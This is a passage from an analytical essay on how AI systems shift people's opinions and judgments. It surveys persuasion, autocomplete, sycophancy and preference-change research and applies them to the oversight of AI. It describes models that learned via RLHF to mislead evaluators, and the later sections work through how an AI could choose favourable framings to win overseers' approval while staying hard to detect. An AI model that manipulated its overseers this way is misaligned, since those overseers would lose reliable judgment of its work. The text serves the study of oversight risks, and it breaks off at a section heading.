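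The second experiment is better evidence of change, because the researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those given biased AI suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and the control group did not. Neither experiment included a long follow-up.

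### Whether writers notice, and whether warnings help

Most participants thought the biased writing assistants were fair. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of the people who agreed with the model's slant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About a fifth of those who disagreed thought the model had affected their argument. In the later experiments, roughly three quarters of the people who had AI help called it "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

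Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help, since similar warnings had worked against misinformation. They warned some people about the bias in the suggestions before the writing task and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in people's opinions.

It isn't clear how the suggestions work. They may persuade writers with good arguments the writers had not thought of. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that the writing favoured the model's side from the first sentence, whereas arguments that gradually won people over should have had more effect later on. Another possibility is self-perception, the usual explanation for the lasting shifts in the Lund surveys. Williams-Ceci also mentions cognitive dissonance and the possibility that the suggested side comes to mind more easily.

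About 30% of the people in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. This counts somewhat against the idea that people have to adopt the AI's words before their opinions change, though people who refuse every suggestion may have differed from the control group to begin with. The result fits query theory fairly well, because a suggestion appears just as the writer is searching for her next thought and gives her a consideration for one side before she has looked for one on the other. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with an opinionated assistant, describes a similar process, in which the interface draws attention to the suggestion and the writer then fits its framing into her own tone and experience. That study did not test cause and effect.

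Autocomplete mainly gives a writer points to consider while she is still forming a view. It is not quite a default, because a writer who does nothing gets no text. When she accepts half a sentence and then supports it, she is also doing what participants did in the Lund political surveys when they argued for answers they had not given.

### Approving a draft of one's own opinion

A complete draft is much more like a default, since it stands unless the writer changes it. In the main experiment in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposal. An AI model then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which the participants had to edit until it reflected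 their opinion.

Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to the one they had written themselves, and about half of the time they said this was because it expressed their opinion better. Yet when readers who did not know which paragraphs came from an AI read the AI version, they thought the writers held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points). Writers had said they did not want an AI to make them seem more extreme. In a second experiment, warning writers that the AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited its paragraph or preferred it.

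These writers may have been making a reasonable trade, since readers also found the AI paragraphs clearer and far more informative, which the writers welcomed, and 4.5 points is not much for any one person. The distortion would matter more to someone who collected thousands of such statements, because all three AI models in the study changed the writers' statements in the same general ways.

The experiments measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions later moved towards the drafts, the way people's opinions in Lund moved towards their altered survey answers. No published experiment seems to have tested an even closer parallel, in which an AI tells someone she earlier expressed a view she never held. The nearest is the swap experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, but the false record there didn't come from an AI and didn't concern people's opinions. The claim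 that an opinion misreported by an AI would persist is therefore an inference from experiments in which people altered the record.

### Arguing with a chatbot

The largest experiments tested open argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

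The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving the models personal information added less than half a point on average, although many people had worried that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The choice of instructions made more difference than either. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

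*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a different team with some of the same members, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants had a typed conversation with one or the other about one of ten British policy issues, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Three experiments with 4,055 participants gave these results.

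| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a four-round tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Also studied the AI's replies and their own results | 9.7 points |
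| AI models | Told to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average by a statistically significant margin.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, to a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The difference is large, but participants were deciding what to do with only £1, which they had just received.

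Speed seems to account for much of the AI's lead over human experts. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, for people as well as AI. But the limits changed length, speed and claims together, so the experiment can't show that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive.

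### True claims and false ones

If people change their minds because they have learned true and relevant facts, the AI has given them better reasons. The conversations did this in part. Most claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100 in an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But the models chose facts to support one side, so even a wholly accurate conversation could leave a person with a lopsided picture.

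The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points. In such conversations, the model made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

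The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, researchers told a model to make up information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing many factual claims. An accurate model might therefore persuade about as well, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

However, people's reactions to the models did little to reward accuracy. In those later experiments, a participant's sense that her partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So people in these conversations knew they were hearing arguments, unlike many of the autocomplete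 users, but they couldn't tell which ones to discount.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

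Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed to reduce the change because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said so. The differences between the groups are more reliable than the 12.6 points, because all three groups talked to the persuasive chatbot, while the 12.6 points is a simple before-and-after change.

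Revealing the chatbot's purpose halved its influence, whereas warnings about biased autocomplete had no effect. This may be because people can more easily discount a claim they know comes from a campaigner than a thought that came up while they were writing their own sentence. But the warnings also differed in content. The chatbot's users read its exact instructions, which nobody has yet tried with a writing assistant.

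Distrust can also stop people from believing well-supported claims. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions, using the consensus among academic economists and under instructions not to deceive. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. The intent notice has the same weakness, since it reduces the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones.

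### How much is left months later

The 2025 team found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the study that tested the debaters rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when people got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

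So a single conversation has a large effect that day and a barely detectable one the following year. The small lasting effect is some evidence that people weren't only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so months later. None of these studies tested the effect of having such conversations every week, as many chatbot users now do.

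The participants were also paid to take part. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they continued for seven, so they seem to have been interested. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political arguments with an AI in ordinary life. This is a good reason to expect smaller effects on voters, but it applies less to annotators and other overseers, whose job is to read what an AI has written.

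These studies provide less evidence about firmly held views than their size might suggest. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people had entrenched opinions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. People who initially opposed a position moved further than average in the 2025 experiments, and in the 2026 ones 48% of them supported it after talking to the AI. But someone can oppose a policy without caring much about it, and moving from 45 to 55 on the scale counts as changing sides. The effects on a settled conviction or a professional judgment could be much smaller.

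### Verdicts without arguments

An AI can also influence people by giving its answer without any reasons. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They then saw the answer of a biased AI, which they knew had been trained for the task, and could change their own. They did so 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Working with the biased AI also made people's own judgments more biased.

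*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people checking facts agreed with an AI 63.3% of the time before seeing its answer and 80.0% afterwards. The AI was always correct, so they became more accurate. On matters of opinion, people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases but moved away from its position in 19.3%, sometimes even though it had agreed with them.

Movement in both directions suggests that some of these opinions were unsettled to begin with. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found something similar with 83 people. Of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, but so did 31% of those with a balanced chatbot and 33% of those with one that took their side. Some of the changes in the first group might well have happened without the disagreement. The figures are rough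 because each group had fewer than 30 people.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

Sycophancy, in AI research, means affirming what a user believes or has done whether or not it is right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested its effects in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a description of a conflict and then an AI response that either endorsed the user's behaviour or gave the view most people would take. In the other, participants discussed a past conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds.

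The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that, in experiments published in *Science* in 2026, people who got the flattering responses took less responsibility for the conflict and were less willing to repair it. They also trusted the model more. The Transmitter reports that participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The experiments compared two kinds of AI response, so part of the difference may come from the non-flattering model making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own.

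Flattery can mislead people without false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows this with a task in which people try to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "rising even numbers" when it is really "any rising numbers", and an AI gives her examples that fit her guess. Every example also fits the real rule, so none is false. But if she takes them for a random sample of sequences that fit the real rule, she should become more confident in her guess, because each example is more likely under a narrower rule.

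Suppose her rule allows a quarter of the sequences that the real rule allows. Each example that fits both is then four times as likely under her rule. If she starts by giving the two rules equal odds, she should be 80% sure of hers after one such example and 94% after two. Examples drawn at random from the real rule would contradict her guess three times out of four, so she would almost certainly find out that she was wrong within three tries.

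In the experiment, 105 people worked with an ordinary GPT model that was not told to flatter them. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, a small effect (d = 0.24). People who instead saw random examples of the real rule came across numbers that did not fit their guess, and were better at finding the rule.

Like a one-sided writing assistant, a flattering model controls which considerations a person meets while she is making up her mind, but the ones it presents support whatever she already thought. It is unlikely to reverse an overseer's judgment, but it could stop her from correcting a mistaken one.

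### Approval for wrong answers

All of this also affects how people judge an AI's own work. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, then had people evaluate the results. The training reward was imperfect, and the models learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

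Wen and colleagues also tried a perfect reward, which a model received only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, training had not improved the model's explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. The model improved at whichever skill was rewarded, being correct or seeming correct. These results come from only two tasks, and the models are now old.

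In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. They had a chatbot write at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one that scored highest. With openly available models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the training did not reward inaccuracy.

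Friendliness can have a similar drawback. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after training for a warmer tone. To isolate sycophancy, the researchers asked each question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. A model that gets the question right without the remark but wrong with it has changed its answer to match the user's.

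Developers can train against such tendencies, but users may not welcome the result. When Röttger and colleagues used reward models to select drafts that stayed closer to the writers' real positions, the drafts became less distorted, but the writers accepted them less often. A developer who then trained on those writers' choices would probably bring the distortion back.

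## What counts as distorting a preference that was never fixed

To say that an AI distorted someone's preference is to compare it with what she would have preferred otherwise. The comparison is fairly easy if she already had a view. The Lund participants had marked an answer on a survey, so researchers could measure how far they later moved from it. The comparison is much harder if she forms her view only when asked, because she has no earlier view to compare it with and any way of asking may affect the answer.

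Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use the endowment effect to illustrate the difficulty. In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they had just received it and $3.12 if they hadn't. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, so being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But that doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

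Some choices have a right answer. If energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. An overseer who approves a program that fails its tests has also made a mistake, however the AI presented it. But an overseer judging which of two condolence messages is kinder may have no such fact to check her answer against. In cases like hers, we need another standard for deciding whether the AI changed what she really wanted, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several.

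### The choice she would make with a clear head

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They judge a decision by whether the person would have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. By this standard, an AI distorts an overseer's judgment if it moves her away from the verdict she would reach under those conditions.

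This standard explains why it is wrong to hide a bug from a reviewer but fine to change her mind by pointing one out. It also leaves her values alone, just as helping a customer find a cheaper tariff gets her what she already wants. A parent who limits a small child's chocolate, by contrast, overrules what the child wants.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification, because it tries to remove the errors from people's choices and recover the preferences underneath. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the errors. Economists describe the shell in detail, but they have no psychological account of how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

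In Thaler and Sunstein's own example, customers in a cafeteria tend to choose whatever food is most prominent, so the director has to decide what to put at the front. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but is otherwise an ordinary person. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect his choice. None of his abilities rules this out. He knows exactly how the cake will affect his health and how much he will enjoy it, but he may still have no settled view about how to weigh health against enjoyment.

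*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one that fits with her other attitudes, without assuming an inner agent who reasoned to it.

That answers the psychological objection, but it leaves open which consistent set of preferences to choose. A student is consistent if she values the mug at $3.12 no matter how someone asks, and she would be just as consistent if she always valued it at $7.12. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends building axioms of rationality, agreed on before deployment, into the way an AI asks for preferences. This would catch contradictions, but the axioms alone can't determine which of two contradictory answers to keep.

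Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker went further in 2001 and proposed choosing for people. Suppose a doctor must pick a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. Their method is to estimate how much the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, remove those effects and act on the corrected preferences. This helps the patient if her dislike of losses is a bias, but if she really minds losses more than gains, it replaces her view with one she never held. A developer could correct annotators' ratings in a similar way.

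### Rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; published in a journal in 2009) proposes a rule for judging welfare that uses only actual choices, not guesses about what people would choose under ideal conditions. Under this rule, option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the "ancillary conditions". These are features such as order, wording or a default that may affect her choice but that the person judging her welfare considers irrelevant.

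Suppose an overseer reviews three AI answers to a patient's question. Answer A is thorough, B is brief, and C recommends a dangerous dose. She always rejects C when she has an alternative, but between A and B she picks whichever comes first.

| Answers available | Choice when A comes before B | Choice when B comes before A | Ranking under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | None |
| A and C | A | A | A is better than C |
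| B and C | B | B | B is better than C |
| A, B and C | A | B | No change |

The rule lets a developer train on her rejection of C and tells them nothing about A and B.

The rule also works for inconsistent choices that have nothing to do with frames. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, which looks like a circle, but picks a when offered all three. Under the rule, a is better than b and b is better than c, but a and c have no ranking, because she chose c in one case and a in the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a circle, as long as we know what she would choose from every finite set of options. Someone who followed it could not be caught in a money pump like the one in which the student lost his points in 1968.

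Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule that always respects people's choices can rank more options. That is a good reason to accept that their rule leaves some options unranked, but it leaves the most unranked where people construct their preferences most. Students with low social security digits priced the keyboard at $16 on average, and students with high digits priced it at $56. If one student's price could vary that much with the digits, then under the rule she should buy at any price below $16 and refuse at any price above $56. At $30, the rule would not rank either choice above the other. Bernheim and Rangel show that this unranked range shrinks as anchors lose their effect, until the rule agrees with ordinary economics.

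The gaps are also a problem for oversight, because an AI can add to them. If it finds one new way of presenting A and B that makes the overseer choose B, the rule no longer ranks A above B, and her approval of B can't count as a mistake. The better an AI is at finding such presentations, the fewer rankings remain for it to violate.

Bernheim and Rangel let analysts leave out choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, but ask them to justify the exclusion, by objective criteria where possible. This solves the problem only if people agree on what counts as manipulation. That is the original question, and we can't settle it from a record of choices alone.

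### Influence through reasons she could inspect

Under another standard, an influence on a person's view is acceptable if it works through reasons that she could examine and would accept as relevant. This standard can be applied even if she had no earlier preference to serve as a baseline. It also fits Hausman's account of preferences, in which preferring one option means ranking it higher after considering everything one thinks relevant. Such a preference resembles a judgment, and it can rest on good or bad grounds.

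This standard sorts many of the experiments sensibly. An AI that points out an error in a medical answer gives the overseer a reason she would accept. An experimenter who swaps a respondent's survey answer gives her a false reason, since she relies on the form only because she thinks she filled it in. A high social security number is not a reason to pay more for a keyboard.

Selective truth is harder to judge. DeKay's experiment shifted people's choices a long way just by changing which true facts the descriptions included. Each fact was a good reason on its own, so anyone objecting to the influence has to show what the whole set left out, which requires some idea of what a fair set would contain.

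People also can't reliably say which reasons moved them, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. One way around this is to tell a person how the influence works and see whether it still affects her. The persuasive chatbot does worse on this test than biased autocomplete, because disclosure weakened only the chatbot's effect. But the test can mislead. Disclosure can weaken an influence by making people distrust good arguments, and an influence can survive disclosure because people can't resist it rather than because it rests on good reasons.

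Some influence that doesn't work through reasons is unavoidable. The cafeteria director has to put something at the front, and an annotation page has to show one answer first. A standard that prohibited all such effects would prohibit asking the question. A more workable standard would prohibit only arrangements that someone chose because they favoured one answer.

### Approval after the fact

People often come to value things that once didn't interest them, and may know more by then. Someone who has learned to enjoy poetry can judge whether the lessons were worthwhile better than she could at the start. This is the argument for asking people later whether they endorse how an AI influenced them.

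Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example of how this can go wrong. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but at the start she might have been horrified by this outcome and called it manipulation.

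Her approval can't justify the influence, because the influence produced it. The same would be true of the people in Lund who argued for altered survey answers and still leaned towards them a week later. Many would have said they agreed with those answers if a researcher had asked.

Approval is better evidence if people still give it after learning what happened, unlike the Swedish voters who were relieved to hear about the trick. But the influence can produce even informed approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. After the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he wants it to always show him them, even if he stops believing in them. He would probably be grateful if he were told what the AI did.

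Relying on the earlier self instead also has a drawback. If a therapy chatbot learns a client's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and then treats those preferences as final, it will encourage the patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

### Eight objectives for an AI that can change people

Carroll and colleagues express these difficulties mathematically. AI researchers often use a model called a Markov decision process, in which an AI takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The same person can therefore score the same action differently after the AI has influenced her.

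If one plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which reward functions count. In Bob's case, his original self scores the first conspiracy video at −100, and his converted self scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, three videos total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI gains by converting him. If only his final opinion counts, even one video scores +100, because he has already been converted when he judges it.

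Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changing her, if she will then be easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Any influence she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeping her as she was, or changing her if that serves her original goals |
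| Natural shifts reward | The people she might have become without the AI | Influence those people would favour, but with no aim of improving on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment | No change to how her preferences would have developed, which may leave little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait, but no long-term plans |
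| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Whatever serves that set, including moving her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could have | Only what all of them rate at least as highly as doing nothing |

Several of these match the standards above. Final reward corresponds to later endorsement. Privileged reward includes correcting people's biases and following what they would then want. ParetoUD resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule in requiring agreement among all of a person's possible points of view. It also has the same weakness, since in Bob's case the only plan that satisfies it is to do nothing.

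Each of the eight objectives either allows influence that people would object to or rules out so much that the AI is of little use. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the final reward objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Training could therefore reward a model for winning them over with flattery or an authoritative tone, or by hiding information.

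Carroll and colleagues deliberately keep their examples simple. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. The analysis also assumes that developers know how people's preferences would change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

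One limit of the model is that it defines influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing. A developer can switch off a recommendation system and see what people watch without it, but an annotator who never sees an answer can't judge it. Her judgment can only be compared with the one she would form if the answer were shown differently, and there are many ways to show it.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers for who likes what, and when, can describe both good and bad influence. If Bob's story were about piano practice that he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but many people would approve of what the AI did. The two stories differ in how Bob came to change, which supports a standard based on the process. The model has no direct way to represent that process because its reward functions don't score changes from one state of mind to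 another as such. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this.

### Judging by the role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the target of AI alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several values, such as honesty and kindness, weighs those values against each other if she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them, and neither option is better.

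They accept that an AI could aim for what a person would want if she were better informed or had reflected longer, but consider this only a partial answer because it covers only changes that come from learning. If her values drift, or she deliberately takes up a new way of life, the later preferences are no more informed than the earlier ones, so more information can't show which to follow.

Their alternative is to judge an AI by the standards of its role, as people judge a teacher or a doctor. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants. It doesn't pretend to know the best option when the choice is hard, and it lets that person's values develop without manipulating them. Everyone affected should have a say in setting these standards.

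Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works partly like this. Annotators usually judge whether a response is truthful or follows its instructions, rather than say what they would like for themselves. If so, the missing baseline is less of a problem, because developers can check a judgment of truthfulness against the facts even if the annotator had no view before being asked. It remains a problem for criteria such as harmlessness, because people have to work out what counts as harmful as they go. The pairs of harm ratings in PluriHarms suggest that rewording a request can affect what they decide.

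The standard of a good assistant also relies on the word "manipulating", which still needs a definition. Replies from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to define it by how a view changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift over time and argues that developers need to know why. An AI should follow the later answers if they reflect better-formed views, but developers might reasonably ignore the change if people gave those answers without considering all the information. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes more structured descriptions of values, to keep outside goals and social pressure from passing as values. These descriptions could, for instance, require a link between each value and real human situations or practices.

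Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go furthest in accepting that AI systems will shape what people want. They note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, often with good reason. They would govern this influence with several conditions together, including reflective endorsement by the people affected, good evidence for the changes, and limits on manipulation. Combining conditions is sensible because each can catch cases the others miss. Alice's approval, for example, would satisfy a simple test of endorsement even though false reassurance about her health is not good evidence.

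### Which standards an organisation can check

The requirement that a ranking hold in every frame is the easiest to test. An overseer can be asked different versions of the same question, as in the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. One reversal shows that the ranking depends on the frame, but matching answers can't prove that it would hold in every frame, however many there are. An overseer may also remember her first answer and repeat it. Using different overseers for each version avoids this, but then the results show only how the frame affects the group, not whether any one person would have changed her mind.

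An organisation can partly check how an AI influenced an overseer by recording everything the AI showed her. Reviewers can then look for false claims and omitted facts. They can also show the AI's instructions to some overseers but not others, and compare the two groups' verdicts. They can't directly observe which reasons changed an overseer's mind, and her own explanation is weak evidence of what those reasons were.

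An organisation can't observe what a reviewer would decide with unlimited attention and complete information, but it can approximate this by giving a second reviewer more time, the source documents and any test results. If the verdict changes because of a fact the first reviewer lacked, the missing fact explains the mistake. If well-informed reviewers still change their answers when the question is reworded, more information is unlikely to reveal a hidden right answer.

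The overseer's later approval is the easiest evidence to collect, but the least reliable on its own. It is stronger evidence if she first sees her original answers and learns how the AI tried to influence her, and stronger still if people the AI never influenced also approve.

None of these checks recovers a true preference from before the question. An organisation can instead agree on a reference procedure, such as showing complete descriptions in both orders with no argument from the AI, and treat consistent departures from that procedure's results as a sign of distortion. The choice of procedure is partly a convention, and another organisation could reasonably choose differently. But it gives reviewers a baseline, as long as people choose the procedure before they see the AI's outputs and the AI has no control over how they apply it.

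## How much room an AI has to move its overseers

Once an organisation has chosen a reference procedure, it can estimate an AI's room for influence, meaning how far the AI could move overseers' judgments away from the results of that procedure without giving them better reasons. The experiments on frames, false records and persuasion can support a large or small estimate, depending on how closely real overseers resemble the students, voters and shoppers who took part.

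### The argument for a wide room

The argument has five premises:

1. Many of the judgments overseers make are close calls about unfamiliar material.
2. The AI helps to decide what an overseer sees and in what words.
3. Training rewards an AI for winning approval.
4. Overseers often don't object when something is wrong.
5. Some of the resulting changes in their views last.

If all five premises hold, an AI could sway many close judgments in its favor and slightly change the standards its overseers apply in the next round. No experiment seems to have tested all five together on the same people, so the evidence for them has to come from different groups.

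There is direct evidence that people who compare chatbot answers face close calls. The online workers in *Aligning to Illusions* agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only slightly more often than chance, and even Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time. These figures don't show how often an engineer deciding whether to approve a database change faces a close call, because that is a different kind of question.

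How much an AI controls what its overseers see depends on how the organisation arranges the work. In ordinary annotation, the developer sets the question, the layout and the order of the answers, while the AI controls only its own text. An AI agent that writes code for an hour and then summarises it for approval controls much more, because the reviewer may read little besides the summary. DeKay's experiment showed that selecting true facts can substantially shift ordinary adults' choices, though not that any AI selects facts to suit itself.

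The evidence that training rewards approval comes from people judging AI output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training raised human approval of the models' answers by 9.4% and 6.0% in two versions of a question-answering task and by 14.3% in programming, but hardly improved their correctness. Evaluators also made more mistakes when judging the trained models, and on the question-answering task they more often marked a wrong answer as right with complete confidence. The models are old, but any training on an imperfect measure of quality could have the same problem. However, the models exploited people's difficulty in checking answers, and the experiment doesn't show that training also teaches a model to exploit frames or false records.

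The most direct evidence that overseers would stay silent comes from *Aligning to Illusions*, where workers let 91% of the swaps pass. The workers had little at stake, and some probably noticed swaps without saying so. That weakens the link between silence and the last premise, because someone who knows the record is wrong has less reason to adopt the view in it.

The claim that changes in overseers' judgment last is extrapolated entirely from follow-ups with Swedes who answered political surveys and British adults who talked to chatbots. None of those follow-ups measured how anyone later judged an AI's work.

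The argument also depends on the influences pushing in the same direction. A thousand small shifts in random directions would mostly cancel out, as random labelling errors do. Training on approval gives some reason to expect a common direction, because what wins approval in one case tends to win it in others.

### Illustration 1: choosing the favourable frame

Suppose an AI submits 100 close cases for approval and can present each one in either of two frames. Overseers approve 60% of cases in one frame and 40% in the other. On average, they approve 50 cases if a coin toss decides the frame and 60 if the AI always uses the favourable one.

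These numbers are invented, but for any two frames, always choosing the one that wins more approvals gains half the gap between their approval rates, compared with choosing by coin toss. If overseers responded as strongly as the people in DeKay's experiment, an AI could gain about 12 approvals per 100 close cases by choosing between "saved" and "die" in the classic descriptions. It could gain about 5 if the descriptions had to be complete, and about 25 if it could choose which true facts to mention.

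The gain applies only to close cases. If 20 of every 100 submissions are close and overseers judge the rest correctly under either framing, the gain is two extra approvals per 100 submissions, not ten.

Nobody changes her mind in this illustration, and a careful overseer could have given each of the approvals, so someone who rechecked a single case would find nothing wrong. The pattern shows up only in the totals, and 100 cases are barely enough to see it, because random frames would produce between 40 and 60 approvals about 95% of the time. With 1,000 cases, that range would be roughly 470 to 530, and 600 approvals would stand out clearly. But an organisation would know what range to expect only if it had also tried random frames.

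### Illustration 2: small shifts that add up

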